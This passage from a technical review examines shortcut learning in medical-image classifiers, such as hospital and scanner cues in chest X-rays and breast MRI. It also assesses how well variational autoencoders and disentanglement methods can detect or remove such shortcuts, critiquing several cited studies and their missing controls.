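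The likely reason is the hospital shortcut that Zech and colleagues demonstrated, since disease rates also differ between these datasets. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of MIMIC images but only 1.3% of NIH images. Using the hospital as a cue therefore raises accuracy for MIMIC patients with the disease and NIH patients without it, whom Compton and colleagues call the shortcut group. It lowers accuracy for MIMIC patients without the disease and NIH patients with it, the leftover group. In 37 of the 47 comparisons with a lower worst-group accuracy, accuracy had risen in the shortcut group and fallen in the leftover group, as expected if the network used this cue.

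The network did worst on part of the leftover group in 44 of those 47 comparisons. But the same was true in 48 of the 61 comparisons where worst-group accuracy had not fallen, which weakens the evidence. Some of the losses may also have occurred without any shortcut, because accuracy depends on the cut-off above which the network reports disease. Adding many healthy images can lower the network's scores everywhere, so that more sick patients fall below the cut-off and are missed.

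The harm tended to be greater when the added dataset had a lower rate of disease than the original. Adding a second dataset almost always improved results for an enlarged heart, but often worsened them for pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that pneumonia is harder to recognise, so the network gains more from the hospital cue. This would fit the work on availability, but they didn't test it, and the hospitals may also have labelled the diseases differently.

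The hospital cue was easy to find. A network could identify which of the four datasets an image came from with 73% accuracy from only the central 8 by 8 pixels, whereas guessing would give 25%.

### Why balancing did not always help

Compton and colleagues then rebalanced the data by discarding healthy images from the dataset with the lower disease rate until both rates matched. Rebalancing improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 comparisons where adding the second hospital's data had done harm. But the network did better than one trained on a single hospital's data in only 33 of those. Rebalancing made the results worse in 26 of the other 61 comparisons.

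Matching disease rates across hospitals can lower worst-group accuracy partly because it discards data. When a disease is rare at one hospital, matching can mean discarding most of that hospital's healthy images. When the size of the training set was held fixed, the share of comparisons in which matching lowered worst-group accuracy fell from 27% to 16%. The team didn't test reweighting, which would keep all the images, but they cite earlier work in which it did about as well as discarding images.

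Rebalancing can also fail to remove the dependence on the hospital. It works in the two-cue example because the scanner cue is independent of the disease sign given the diagnosis, so it becomes useless once its link to the diagnosis is gone. In a real image, the two cues may be mixed. Suppose one hospital's software makes lungs look slightly whiter, and early pneumonia does the same. After rebalancing, the hospital by itself no longer predicts pneumonia. But if a lung looks slightly white and it is unclear which hospital the image came from, the chance of pneumonia still depends on how likely the image is to have come from that hospital. The network learns this likelihood from its two training hospitals, and the learned value may be wrong at a third.

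Compton and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Puli and colleagues that describes this situation, in which the image doesn't fully reveal the hospital. They give atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, as a possible example. Rebalancing failed most often for this label, and the network's features identified the hospital with 93% accuracy, compared with 99% for other labels.

### Pooling hundreds of datasets

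Developers of large 3D models now combine far more than two sources. Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, gathered 564,885 CT, MRI and other 3D scans from 1,034 public datasets and looked for duplicates. They shrank each scan to a grid of 16 by 16 by 16 values and recorded whether each value was above or below the median. They counted two scans as duplicates if these records differed at no more than 100 of the 4,096 grid positions. For some datasets they adapted the method or traced the overlaps by hand.

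An automatic search found 118,487 pairs of duplicates, involving 64,888 scans. Removing the extra copies would shrink the collection by 7.2%. The true number of duplicates is probably higher, because the search misses many copies that were cropped, rotated or reconstructed differently. In a manual check of 4,000 pairs that it had not flagged, 974 were duplicates.

The main danger for shortcut research is that a supposedly external test set may contain training images. Kirchhoff and colleagues also argue that duplicate images encourage shortcuts by giving some scanners or hospitals too much weight in training. They measured the duplication but did not train networks to test this effect.

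### Planting a cue

Researchers who add a cue to images know exactly which images have it and how strongly it predicts the label. In *Source Matters*, Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024) chose their cues using a classification of confounders they call MICCAT (Medical Imaging Contextualized Confounder Taxonomy). It divides confounders into patient-level ones, which are demographic (such as age and sex) or anatomical, and environment-level ones, which are external (such as tags and medical devices) or part of the imaging (such as noise and motion blur).

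The team added a cue (a small tag, slight smoothing or faint noise) to chest X-rays and CT slices with a lung mass. The smoothing and noise were practically invisible. In another experiment, they selected unaltered X-rays so that women were more likely to have the disease label. They varied the share of diseased training images with the cue from none to all. In the test set, they reversed the association, so that only the healthy images had the cue.

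One experiment compared networks pretrained on ImageNet (everyday photographs) with networks pretrained on RadImageNet (medical images). The two did about equally well on ordinary internal tests. On the reversed CT test with the tag, the ImageNet network's AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.02 as the association in training grew from absent to complete, while the RadImageNet network's AUC fell to 0.22. With smoothing, the AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.01 for ImageNet and from 0.83 to 0.60 for RadImageNet.

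Medical pretraining seems to have reduced the reliance on some cues without preventing it, so Juodelyte and colleagues are too generous in calling RadImageNet robust to shortcuts. The RadImageNet network's AUC of 0.22 means it usually ranked healthy slices with a tag above diseased slices without one. On X-rays, which RadImageNet doesn't include, the RadImageNet and ImageNet networks both relied heavily on noise. Pretraining on everyday photographs may not cause the problem, since CT networks that started from random weights did about as badly as the ImageNet ones.

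The networks relied less on noise when every image had some and only the amount differed between the classes. This fits the idea that availability matters, because telling two noise levels apart is harder than detecting whether there is any noise.

### Cues within one hospital

In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) mostly used cues that were already in the data. They trained networks on breast MRI scans of more than 900 patients, all from Duke, to distinguish slices with a tumour from slices without one. For each experiment, they took all the tumour slices from one group of patients and all the tumour-free slices from another. In one experiment, the tumour slices came from 1.5-tesla scanners and the tumour-free slices from 3-tesla scanners. The validation set had the same association, while the test set consisted of 150 randomly chosen patients. The table gives the accuracy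 of ResNet-50, one of their two networks.

| Property linked to the label | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (small random sample) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Magnetic field strength | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Vertical flip, added by the team | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Ethnicity | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Menopause | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Type of surgery | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Every property in the last five rows separated the two classes perfectly in training. By the two-cue calculation, each should have dominated the diagnosis if the network could detect it in the image. Only field strength and the flip did, and both gave similar results when the team repeated the experiment ten times with different patients. Ethnicity and menopause did less harm, probably because they are hard to detect from a single slice. A perfect association in the patient records is therefore not enough to create a strong shortcut.

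Won and colleagues could not tell the images from the two scanner types apart by eye. They did not change the field strength of any image, so the network may have used something else that differed between the scanners, such as their settings.

### From planted cues to natural ones

An experiment with a planted cue can prove that a network is able to use that cue, because nothing else differs between the images with and without it. Researchers can also use the experiment to test methods for detecting shortcuts, since they know which cue they planted. It doesn't show how often networks use such cues in practice, because the researchers choose how strongly the cue predicts the label. That choice also affects how well methods for separating disease from confounder appear to work. In ordinary hospital data, a cue rarely predicts the label perfectly, although the early COVID-19 datasets came close.

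Reversed tests exaggerate how much accuracy a model would lose at a new hospital. In the two-cue example, accuracy is 50% at a hospital where the scanner and the disease are unrelated, but it would be 5% on a test set where the scanner association was reversed. The reversed test is a sensitive way to detect reliance on a cue, but it doesn't predict performance at a new hospital.

Planted cues are also more uniform than natural ones. Juodelyte and colleagues acknowledge that their tag and smoothing lack the variety of real artefacts. With patient sex, their most realistic cue, the two kinds of pretraining differed less, by 0.12 in AUC on average. A natural site signature may be harder to learn than a tag because it varies from image to image, or easier because it affects the whole image in several ways at once.

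Researchers can avoid some of these problems by leaving the images unaltered and changing only which patients enter the training set, as Zech and colleagues did with their artificial cohorts and Won and colleagues did with field strength. The cue is then as varied and as hard to detect as it is in practice, and only its association with the disease is artificial.

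## What disentanglement means and what it can guarantee

A hospital checking a new model usually doesn't know which cue to look for, unlike researchers who planted one themselves. A disentangled representation might help if a person could see what each part controls and check whether that part predicts the label. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) points out that the field has no single accepted definition of disentanglement. The usual idea is that changing one factor while the others stay fixed should change only one latent number, or one group of numbers.

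Researchers use "disentanglement" for two kinds of method. In unsupervised disentanglement, a network is trained on images alone and has to separate the factors without labels for them. In supervised splitting, the developer has labels for the disease and the confounder, and trains a separate block of latent variables for each, as Müller and Berens do. Only unsupervised disentanglement could expose a cue that nobody had thought of, but its guarantees are weaker.

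### How a variational autoencoder works

Most unsupervised methods build on the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. It consists of two networks, an encoder and a decoder, which learn together. Each image goes through three steps:

1. The encoder reads the image and outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every latent number.
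2. For every latent number, the program draws a random value ε from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1) and computes z = μ + σε.
3. The decoder turns the list of z values back into an image.

Because all the randomness is in ε, the optimiser can still calculate how a small change in μ or σ would affect the rebuilt image. Training minimises this loss:

loss = reconstruction error + β × D

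D = sum over the latent numbers of ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The reconstruction error measures how far the rebuilt image is from the original. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of z for this image is from a standard normal. Kingma and Welling's version has β = 1, and the β-VAE makes β adjustable, usually above 1.

D penalizes the information that z carries about the image. If μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, D is zero, but z is pure noise and gives the decoder no information about the image. A latent number with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 adds 0.82 nats to D, and one with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 adds 3.81 nats. A nat is about 1.44 bits.

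After training, researchers usually skip the random step and use the means as the latent representation. To see what a latent number controls, they change it in steps, for example from −3 to 3, keep the others fixed and decode each version into an image. This is called a latent traversal.

### What raising β gains and costs

Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, trained two networks on pictures of a blurred dot that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. The network with β = 1 spread the position over four latent numbers, and a small step in one of them sometimes made the dot jump or appear twice. The network with β = 150 used two latent numbers, and a small step in either moved the dot slightly.

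Noise in the code makes neighbouring codes easy to confuse, and this confusion increases the reconstruction error least when neighbouring codes stand for similar images. This explains why the code is smooth, but not why a latent number should match a factor a person would recognise. Burgess and colleagues suggest that factors such as position and size affect the reconstruction error by different amounts, so the network does better by encoding one more precisely than the other. Because the noise is independent for each latent number, the network can do this only by using different latent numbers for the two factors.

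A higher β loses detail. In another experiment, Burgess and colleagues gave a network the true factors of simple white shapes and limited how much information it could pass on. At 3.1 nats, the rebuilt pictures showed only the shape's position. Size appeared by 7.3 nats, the kind of shape by 15.4 and its rotation by 23.8.

By the same logic, a β-VAE trained on chest X-rays would probably encode the patient's position, zoom or brightness before a small nodule, which affects few pixels. Encoding the amount of scanner noise would hardly lower the reconstruction error, because a decoder can't reproduce random noise pixel by pixel. A β-VAE could therefore leave out the kind of faint noise that Juodelyte and colleagues' classifiers used as a shortcut.

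Some later methods partly avoid this problem. *Improving Explainability of Disentangled Representations using Multipath-Attribution Mappings* (Klein, Carvalho and colleagues, 2022) uses one that splits the average of D into three parts: the information the latent numbers carry about the image, the dependence among the latent numbers (their total correlation), and how far each one's distribution departs from a standard normal. Increasing only the penalty on total correlation discourages dependence without increasing the penalty on information.

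Setting β too low also makes a shortcut harder to find. In *Shortcut Invariance*, Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) coloured handwritten digits so that colour was a strong cue to the label. At β = 2, one latent number correlated with the label at about 0.72, and varying it changed the colour while mostly preserving the digit. At small β, the correlation was spread over many latent numbers.

### Why images alone can't pick the axes

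Locatello and colleagues proved that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data. For any two or more independent factors, infinitely many other sets of latent numbers produce exactly the same distribution of images, even though every number in them depends on every factor. Images alone are therefore not enough to identify the disentangled set.

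The simplest example is a rotation. Let a be a patient's position and b the opacity of the lungs, and suppose they are independent standard normal variables. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

Both u and v have a variance of ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½(1 − 1) = 0. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so u and v have the same joint distribution as a and b. A decoder that receives u and v can recover a as (u + v)/√2 and b as (u − v)/√2, and draw the same images. But changing u while holding v fixed moves the patient and clouds the lungs at the same time.

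The result doesn't depend on the normal distribution's symmetry, since the proof also covers other distributions, such as the uniform. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) show in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* that the problem arises whenever the assumed distribution of the latent numbers is the same for every image. Despite the theorem, the β-VAE may still find the right axes in practice if the factors affect the reconstruction error by different amounts, as Burgess and colleagues suggest. But that is an assumption about the data that a user can't check from the images alone.

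Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets of simple images with known factors. They tried six penalty strengths per method and 50 random seeds per strength, where the seed set the starting weights. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest was due to the seed. Two runs with identical settings could therefore score very differently, and no measure that worked without labels, including reconstruction error, reliably identified the better one.

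The experiments also showed that a stronger penalty generally made the sampled z values less dependent on one another but made the means more dependent, except in one method that penalised correlation between the means directly. People use the means rather than the samples, so they may find correlations even though training appeared to have made the latent numbers independent.

### When the shortcut and the disease go together

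So far the factors have been independent, but a shortcut exists because a cue and the disease are associated. Suppose that position p and lung opacity o each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The rotated axes are again the scaled sum and difference:

variance of (p + o)/√2 = (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9)/2 = 1.9

variance of (p − o)/√2 = (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9)/2 = 0.1

The sum and difference are uncorrelated, but position and opacity are correlated. If the variables are normally distributed, the sum and difference are also independent, and rescaling them to a variance of 1 gives exactly the distribution that VAE training favours. Increasing the sum by one standard deviation raises position and opacity by 0.97 each. Increasing the difference by one standard deviation raises position by only 0.22 and lowers opacity by the same amount. If both factors affect the pixels about equally, a strong penalty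 may remove the difference, leaving one latent number that represents the shortcut and the disease together.

Other independent pairs exist, such as position and the part of opacity that position doesn't predict. But if these are the decoder's inputs, changing the position number still changes the predicted part of the opacity. No independent pair can avoid this, because if one latent number depended only on position and another only on opacity, and each kept all the information about its factor, the two numbers would be as strongly associated as position and opacity are.

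Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, prove that when the true factors are correlated and a model assumes independent latent numbers, the model must mix the factors to fit the data perfectly. A disentangled model would generate too many unusual combinations, such as clear lungs in the position typical of cloudy ones. With a correlation of 0.9, the misfit is −½ ln(1 − 0.9²), or 0.83 nats per image. In a β-VAE that encodes both factors precisely, the penalty that β multiplies includes this misfit, so raising β can push the model away from the disentangled solution.

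To test this, they trained 2,880 unsupervised models with the same six methods. In one dataset of computer-drawn objects, they varied the correlation between object size and viewing angle. The table shows how hard it was to separate pairs of factors in the latent representation. Higher scores mean more mixing.

| Correlation between size and angle | Size and angle | Median of the other pairs |
|---|---|---|
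| None | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Weak | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Medium | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Strong | 0.38 | 0.09 |

In the best-scoring model trained on the strongly correlated data, two latent numbers each controlled both size and angle. One varied them along the main line of the correlation and the other varied them across it, like the sum and difference above. The effect was much smaller in two other datasets. On images of a robot arm, the score for the correlated pair rose only from 0.16 to 0.20.

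The model did not disentangle size and angle, but its mixed representations still contained information about both. It could reconstruct objects with combinations of size and angle that were absent from training, and the codes for these objects extended the pattern of the training codes in an orderly way.

The same appears to be true of medical images. In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023) trained a β-VAE on the COVID-19 X-rays from DeGrave and colleagues' audit to search them for shortcuts. Changing one latent number altered both the patient's position and the appearance of the lungs. They argue that a person can still notice the position in the traversal, which is plausible for such a visible cue. But the traversal doesn't show whether a classifier would use the position, the lungs or both.

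In the extreme case, two factors are perfectly correlated, so their difference has no variance and no training image shows one changing without the other. When Klein and colleagues gave each kind of handwritten digit its own colour, one latent number captured both the colour and the digit. A cue can also spread over several latent numbers. In their retinal scans, the cut edges of the image appeared mainly in one latent number, which also controlled rotation, and more faintly in another, which controlled many other features.

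### Information that restores the axes

A model is identifiable if the observed data determine its latent variables, apart from harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling them. Images alone don't make a model identifiable, but several kinds of extra information can.

**Labels for some factors.** *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) describes semi-supervised methods, in which a few images have labels for all their factors. Träuble and colleagues repaired a trained model using labels for only size and angle. They found the two latent numbers that mixed these factors, fitted a linear regression to predict the true size and angle from them, and replaced them with the predictions. With 100 labelled images, the mixing score under strong correlation fell from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 labels lowered it only to 0.15. The linear repair can fail if the factors are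 spread over more than two latent numbers or have no natural order, such as scanner make, though a nonlinear one may help.

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) uses pairs of images that share some factors but differ in others. It proves that knowing how many factors differ, without knowing which, can be enough to learn a disentangled representation. The algorithm encodes each image as a list of numbers and compares the two lists entry by entry. It treats the entries that differ least as shared and replaces each with its average across the two images, so the network can use only the remaining entries to represent what changed.

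Träuble and colleagues trained models on pairs of images from correlated data. The images in each pair differed in one factor. When that factor was size, both sizes were ones that often occurred with the pair's viewing angle. The pairs therefore preserved the correlation, but size still changed slightly while the angle stayed fixed. The models separated the factors much better, often perfectly, even when the correlation was strong.

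The medical equivalent is to scan one patient on two machines. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) uses the term match pairing for pairs that share a known set of factors, which fits this case. Such pairs could separate the scanner from the patient, but not the patient's disease from the rest of the anatomy, because neither changes within a pair. The patient may also lie differently the second time, so position would change along with the scanner. Pairs are easier to get in pathology, where a laboratory can scan the same slide on several machines, as in PLISM.

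People can also label pairs of images as similar or not in a given respect, as in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement by Pairwise Similarities* (Chen and Batmanghelich, 2019).

**Known environments.** Khemakhem and colleagues let the distribution of the latent numbers depend on something observed alongside the image, such as a class label or the time, and prove that this can make the model identifiable. The observed variable could be the hospital. Suppose factors a and b are independent at two hospitals, and each has a variance of 1 at both, except that a has a variance of 4 at the second. The rotated variables u and v are uncorrelated at the first hospital, but at the second they have a covariance of ½(4 − 1) = 1.5 and a correlation of 0.6. Of the two pairs, only a and b are independent at both hospitals.

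If the hospitals differed only in the averages of a and b, u and v would be independent at both, so knowing the hospital wouldn't help rule out such mixtures. Khemakhem and colleagues therefore require more than a shift in averages. They also assume that the factors are independent within each environment. This could hold for a scanner cue that is linked to disease only through the hospital, but it fails for chest drains, which are correlated with collapsed lungs within every hospital.

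These guarantees depend on mathematical conditions that medical images may not meet. The theorem on pairs, for example, assumes unlimited data and images from which every factor can be recovered exactly. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may fail in practice and use experiments to show that the algorithm is still useful. Those experiments used benchmark images with a handful of known factors, far fewer than a chest X-ray has.

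### Splitting by label

Supervised splitting mostly avoids the rotation problem because the labels specify what each block should predict, and the individual numbers within a block don't need to mean anything. But it can only separate a confounder that the developer already suspects and has labels for, so it can't discover unknown ones.

Penalizing dependence between the blocks also causes problems when the cues are correlated. In the two-cue example, the scanner matched the diagnosis for 95% of training patients, so a block that held only the correct diagnosis would still identify the scanner 95% of the time. The penalty would therefore discourage the block from encoding the diagnosis correctly. Rebalancing the data first removes this conflict.

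Some methods try to split the representation without labels for the shortcut. One of them, Chroma-VAE, trains a classifier on one part of the latent representation to draw the shortcut there, then makes its diagnosis from the other part. Pal and colleagues found that this worked with a nearest-neighbour classifier but lost most of its robustness with logistic regression. The other part still contained the shortcut information at a smaller scale, and logistic regression could compensate with larger weights. On lymph-node images from two hospitals left out of training, Chroma-VAE reached 74.5% accuracy, compared with 81.6% for ordinary training.

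Pal and colleagues' own method keeps the whole representation but, during training, adds the most noise to the latent numbers that correlate most strongly with the label, on the assumption that these contain the shortcut. Its accuracy at the two new hospitals was 83.3%, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points between runs, so the gain over ordinary training is uncertain. The assumption is also risky in medicine, because if a genuine sign of disease predicts the label better than the scanner does, the method adds the most noise to that sign.

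### Scoring disentanglement

Researchers score disentanglement by comparing the latent numbers with the true factors. In their study of 12,000 models, Locatello and colleagues used six scores:

- The BetaVAE score holds one factor fixed across a set of images and measures how accurately a linear classifier can tell which one.
- The FactorVAE score does much the same with a majority vote.
- The mutual information gap (MIG) compares how much the two most informative latent numbers reveal about each factor.
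- The SAP score makes a similar comparison using prediction errors.
- Modularity measures whether each latent number depends on at most one factor.
- DCI Disentanglement measures whether each latent number is important for predicting only one factor.

For a single factor, the MIG is:

MIG = (information in the best latent number − information in the second best) / total information in the factor

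Suppose a factor has two equally likely values, so it holds one bit of information. If one latent number carries 0.8 bits about it and the next best carries 0.1, the MIG is 0.7. If the top two carry 0.5 bits each, the MIG is 0.

The MIG can miss the kind of mixing that matters most for shortcuts. If one latent number carries most of the information about both position and lung opacity, and no other carries much about either, both factors get a high score. Modularity and DCI Disentanglement are designed to penalise this. In Locatello and colleagues' experiments, all the scores except Modularity tended to be correlated, but how strongly varied between datasets.

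An average over many factors can also hide one badly mixed pair. Träuble and colleagues found that standard scores over all the factors were not enough to reveal the mixing of size and angle, so they scored pairs of factors separately. For a shortcut, the pair that matters is the cue and the disease, and separating the other factors well helps little.

All six scores require the true factors, which Klein and colleagues note are known only for synthetic images. A hospital could score the factors it has recorded, such as the scanner and the patient's sex. Someone has to look at the traversals to recognise a cue that nobody recorded.

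## Searching a dataset for shortcuts with variational autoencoders

A VAE with 32 latent numbers produces 32 traversals to look through, and many of them will have nothing to do with the diagnosis. Müller and colleagues rank the latent numbers by how strongly each is associated with the label, so that a person looks at only the top few. The method requires images and labels but no list of suspected cues.

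### How the method works

The search has five steps:

1. Train a β-VAE on the images, without using the labels.
2. Run every image through the encoder and keep the mean of each latent number.
3. For each latent number, measure how far apart its values are in different classes, and record the largest distance between any two classes.
4. Freeze the encoder, train a linear classifier to predict the label from the latent numbers, and add up the absolute weights that it gives to each one.
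5. Show a person the traversals of the highest-ranked latent numbers, and ask whether each one shows a valid sign or a shortcut.

Step 3 uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the values in one group would have to move to match the other group. For two groups of equal size, it can be calculated by sorting both, pairing the values in order and averaging the gaps. For example, if a latent number is −1, 0 and 1 for three healthy patients and 1, 2 and 3 for three sick ones, each value moves by 2, so the distance is 2. If the sick patients had −3, 0 and 3 instead, the values would move by 2, 0 and 2, giving a distance of 1.33, even though both groups have the same average. A linear classifier would find nothing useful in the second case, so the two rankings can disagree.

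Doubling all the values of a latent number doubles its Wasserstein distance but halves the weight the classifier needs, so the rankings are only fair if the latent numbers have a similar spread. Müller and colleagues tune the β-VAE with this in mind. They start with 32 latent numbers and β = 1, remove any latent numbers that vary much less than a standard normal variable, and then raise β as far as they can while keeping all the rest informative. This tuning doesn't require knowing the shortcut.

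Each traversal runs from the lowest to the highest value found in the dataset. As a check, the person can look at the real images with the most extreme values, because these don't depend on the quality of the decoder.

### Results on six datasets

Müller and colleagues tried the method on five image datasets and one set of speech recordings, which they converted into images of sound frequency over time. The table gives the rank of the latent number that contained the cue.

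| Dataset | Label | Cue | Rank by distance | Rank by weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | COVID-19 or not | Patient position | 1 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| Coloured digits | Digit group | Colour | 1 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| Lemons | Fruit quality | Zoom | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Birds | Water or land bird | Background | 2 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
| Speech | Real or fake | Silence at the start | 2 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
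| Celebrity photographs | Hair colour | Gender | 3 of 32 | 3 of 32 |

The X-rays came from GitHub-COVID and the NIH collection, the same pairing as in DeGrave and colleagues' first dataset. At one end of the traversal the chest fills the frame, as it tends to in the COVID-19 images, and at the other the patient appears further away, with black bands above and below. The only new discovery came from the lemon images, where photographers had mostly taken the bad fruit in close-up and the good fruit from a distance.

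Only 408 of the 112,528 X-rays (0.4%) showed COVID-19, so the β-VAE must have learned about position almost entirely from the NIH images, where position also varies. A cue found only in the COVID-19 images, such as the arrows that DeGrave and colleagues noticed, would have had almost no effect on the average reconstruction error. Position is the only shortcut that Müller and colleagues report for this dataset, although the earlier audit had also found side markers, annotations and image borders.

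The method did better than heatmaps on the celebrity photographs. Heatmaps for an ordinary classifier highlighted the hair, forehead and eyes, which did not reveal that gender predicted hair colour, while the traversal visibly changed the person's gender. On the lemons, the heatmaps did reveal a problem by highlighting the background.

### Missing controls

Müller and colleagues conclude that if a dataset contains a shortcut, a person needs to review only the top three latent numbers to find it. Six successes are too little evidence for this, because all six datasets contained shortcuts. Every ranking has a top three, even when the labels are random, so the method could also raise false alarms on data without shortcuts. The experiments can't show how often that would happen.

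They also don't report blinding the judges or say how many there were. Researchers already knew the cue in five of the six datasets. Someone who expects a change in position will probably find one in a blurred traversal more easily than someone who doesn't know what to look for.

They also don't give results for repeated training runs. They say that the cue can end up in a different latent number from run to run, but that any VAE with well-chosen settings should encode it somewhere. This assertion is worth testing because Locatello and colleagues found that disentanglement depends heavily on the random seed.

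*Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts* (2023) includes the kind of control that is missing here. It compares the explanations produced for two models with identical set-ups, both trained on data without a shortcut. The explanations differed, but less than when one of the models had learned a shortcut. A similar baseline for the ranking would be easy to get by shuffling the labels many times and recording the largest Wasserstein distance each time. This would show which associations could be due to chance, but a real association could still be a sign of the disease rather than a shortcut.

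### Why a person has to judge the candidates

Real signs of disease also differ between sick and healthy patients, so they rank highly too. The ranking depends on how well each cue predicts the label, not on whether a doctor should trust it. If each cue in the earlier two-cue example had its own latent number, the scanner would rank first. If the scanner matched the diagnosis for only 70% of patients, less often than the disease sign does, the disease sign would rank first.

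Müller and colleagues argue that a person will always be needed to decide whether an association is valid, because that takes knowledge the dataset doesn't contain. This seems right for a single dataset. Data from several hospitals might help, since an association that holds at only one of them is suspicious, but comparing hospitals wouldn't reveal a shortcut like chest drains, which accompany collapsed lungs everywhere.

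Critical Data's *VAE (Variational Autoencoder) Shortcut Detection* describes a software toolkit that rates a dataset's shortcut risk without a person's judgement. The toolkit flags every latent number whose normalised classifier weight exceeds a threshold, 0.5 by default. It reports a high risk if at least half of the latent numbers are flagged, a moderate risk if fewer than half but at least one are, and a low risk if none are. A dataset with one overwhelming shortcut, captured by a single latent number, would therefore be rated moderate, while a dataset in which the disease changes many aspects of the image could be rated high. The flags may be useful as a list of things to look at, but the risk level shouldn't be relied on by itself.

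Even a correct judgement applies only to the dataset. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues distinguish between inspecting the data and inspecting a trained model, and this method inspects the data. The linear classifier in step 4 uses the VAE's latent numbers, which the hospital's classifier does not use. The hospital's classifier may not rely on the cue that ranks first, much as Won and colleagues' networks were only mildly affected by ethnicity even though it predicted the label perfectly. It may also rely on a cue that the VAE did not capture. Someone therefore still has to test the candidate shortcuts on the hospital's classifier.

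Researchers can use the same features to compare datasets instead of diagnoses. *Domain Shift in Echocardiography* (2026) does this with heart ultrasound images recorded under different conditions. It uses a VAE alongside hand-designed measurements because choosing measurements by hand can introduce bias. A latent number that separates both hospitals and diagnoses is worth checking as a possible shortcut, but it isn't proof of one. If one hospital's patients are sicker, a sign of disease will also separate the hospitals.

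### Tracing a decision through latent numbers

Klein and colleagues get closer to the classifier by building one on top of the latent numbers. They train a VAE with ten latent numbers, freeze its encoder and train a small network to make the diagnosis from those ten values. They then calculate three kinds of attribution, mainly with Expected Gradients and with occlusion maps, which record how the output changes as a blank square slides across the image:

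- From the pixels to the diagnosis, which is an ordinary saliency map.
- From the latent numbers to the diagnosis, which shows which of the ten the classifier used.
- From the pixels to each latent number, which lets a person check their reading of its traversal.

A variational autoencoder can expose a diffuse cue such as brightness if one of its latent variables encodes it, because the cue's whole effect is then attributed to that variable. A saliency map spreads the same effect thinly over all the pixels.

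Klein and colleagues first tested this on handwritten digits whose colour predicted the digit perfectly. The attributions showed that the classifier relied almost entirely on the latent number that encoded colour. When some of the training images broke the pattern, the classifier also used other latent numbers, and its accuracy on new combinations of digit and colour rose. All the classifiers scored 100% on ordinary validation data, so those scores couldn't distinguish them.

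Their main medical experiment used cross-sections of the retina from healthy people and patients with one of three diseases. Many scans had cut edges that were nearly identical across a patient's scans, so a network could learn to recognise patients by them. A saliency map for one healthy scan highlighted the top and bottom of the image, which suggested that the classifier was using the cuts. But the latent numbers that mattered most for that scan controlled the sharpness and curvature of the outer retina, not the cuts. Klein and colleagues conclude that the classifier didn't use the cuts, and that the saliency map could have led someone to crop the images unnecessarily.

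This conclusion rests mainly on one scan. When importance was averaged over 200 scans, a different latent number ranked highest. The classifier was also weak, probably because its encoder was frozen and it had only ten latent numbers to work with. In a related test with labels for about 2% of the data, its balanced accuracy was 60% with β = 1 and 55% with β = 4. The same network reached 83% when the team kept training the encoder. That more accurate network might well use the cuts.

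The second medical experiment used photographs of skin lesions. The classifier wrongly classified a harmless mole as melanoma. The saliency map was spread almost evenly over the image, but the latent numbers indicated that skin brightness and lesion size had contributed most to the mistake. Klein and colleagues leave it to an expert to decide whether either is a shortcut. This is hard to decide for brightness because fair skin is a real risk factor for melanoma, but lighting can also make a photograph bright.

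### Treating the strongest associations as shortcuts

Two other methods need no expert because they assume that the cue most closely tied to the label is the shortcut. *Chroma-VAE* (Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) bases this assumption on the observation that networks prefer cues that predict the label and take little information to encode. As described earlier, the method draws the shortcut into the first part of the latent representation and makes the diagnosis from the second. It also uses both parts to reconstruct the image, so the second should keep the other features.

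This worked well on coloured digits. Colour matched the label for 90% of the training images and 10% of the test images, while the digit's shape matched the label for 75% of both. An ordinary classifier reached 17.8% accuracy on the test images and Chroma-VAE reached 72.4%, close to the 75% that shape alone allows. Raising β to 10 lowered Chroma-VAE's accuracy to 62.8%, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the correlation between colour and shape.

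Chest X-rays were much harder. The team trained on 20,000 images, about half from NIH and half from CheXpert, with pneumonia in 10% of the NIH images and 90% of the CheXpert ones. The table compares ordinary training, Chroma-VAE and Just Train Twice, which retrains a network with extra weight on the images it first got wrong.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.0% | 10.3% |
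| Just Train Twice | 64.2% | 52.3% |
| Chroma-VAE | 59.9% | 57.8% |

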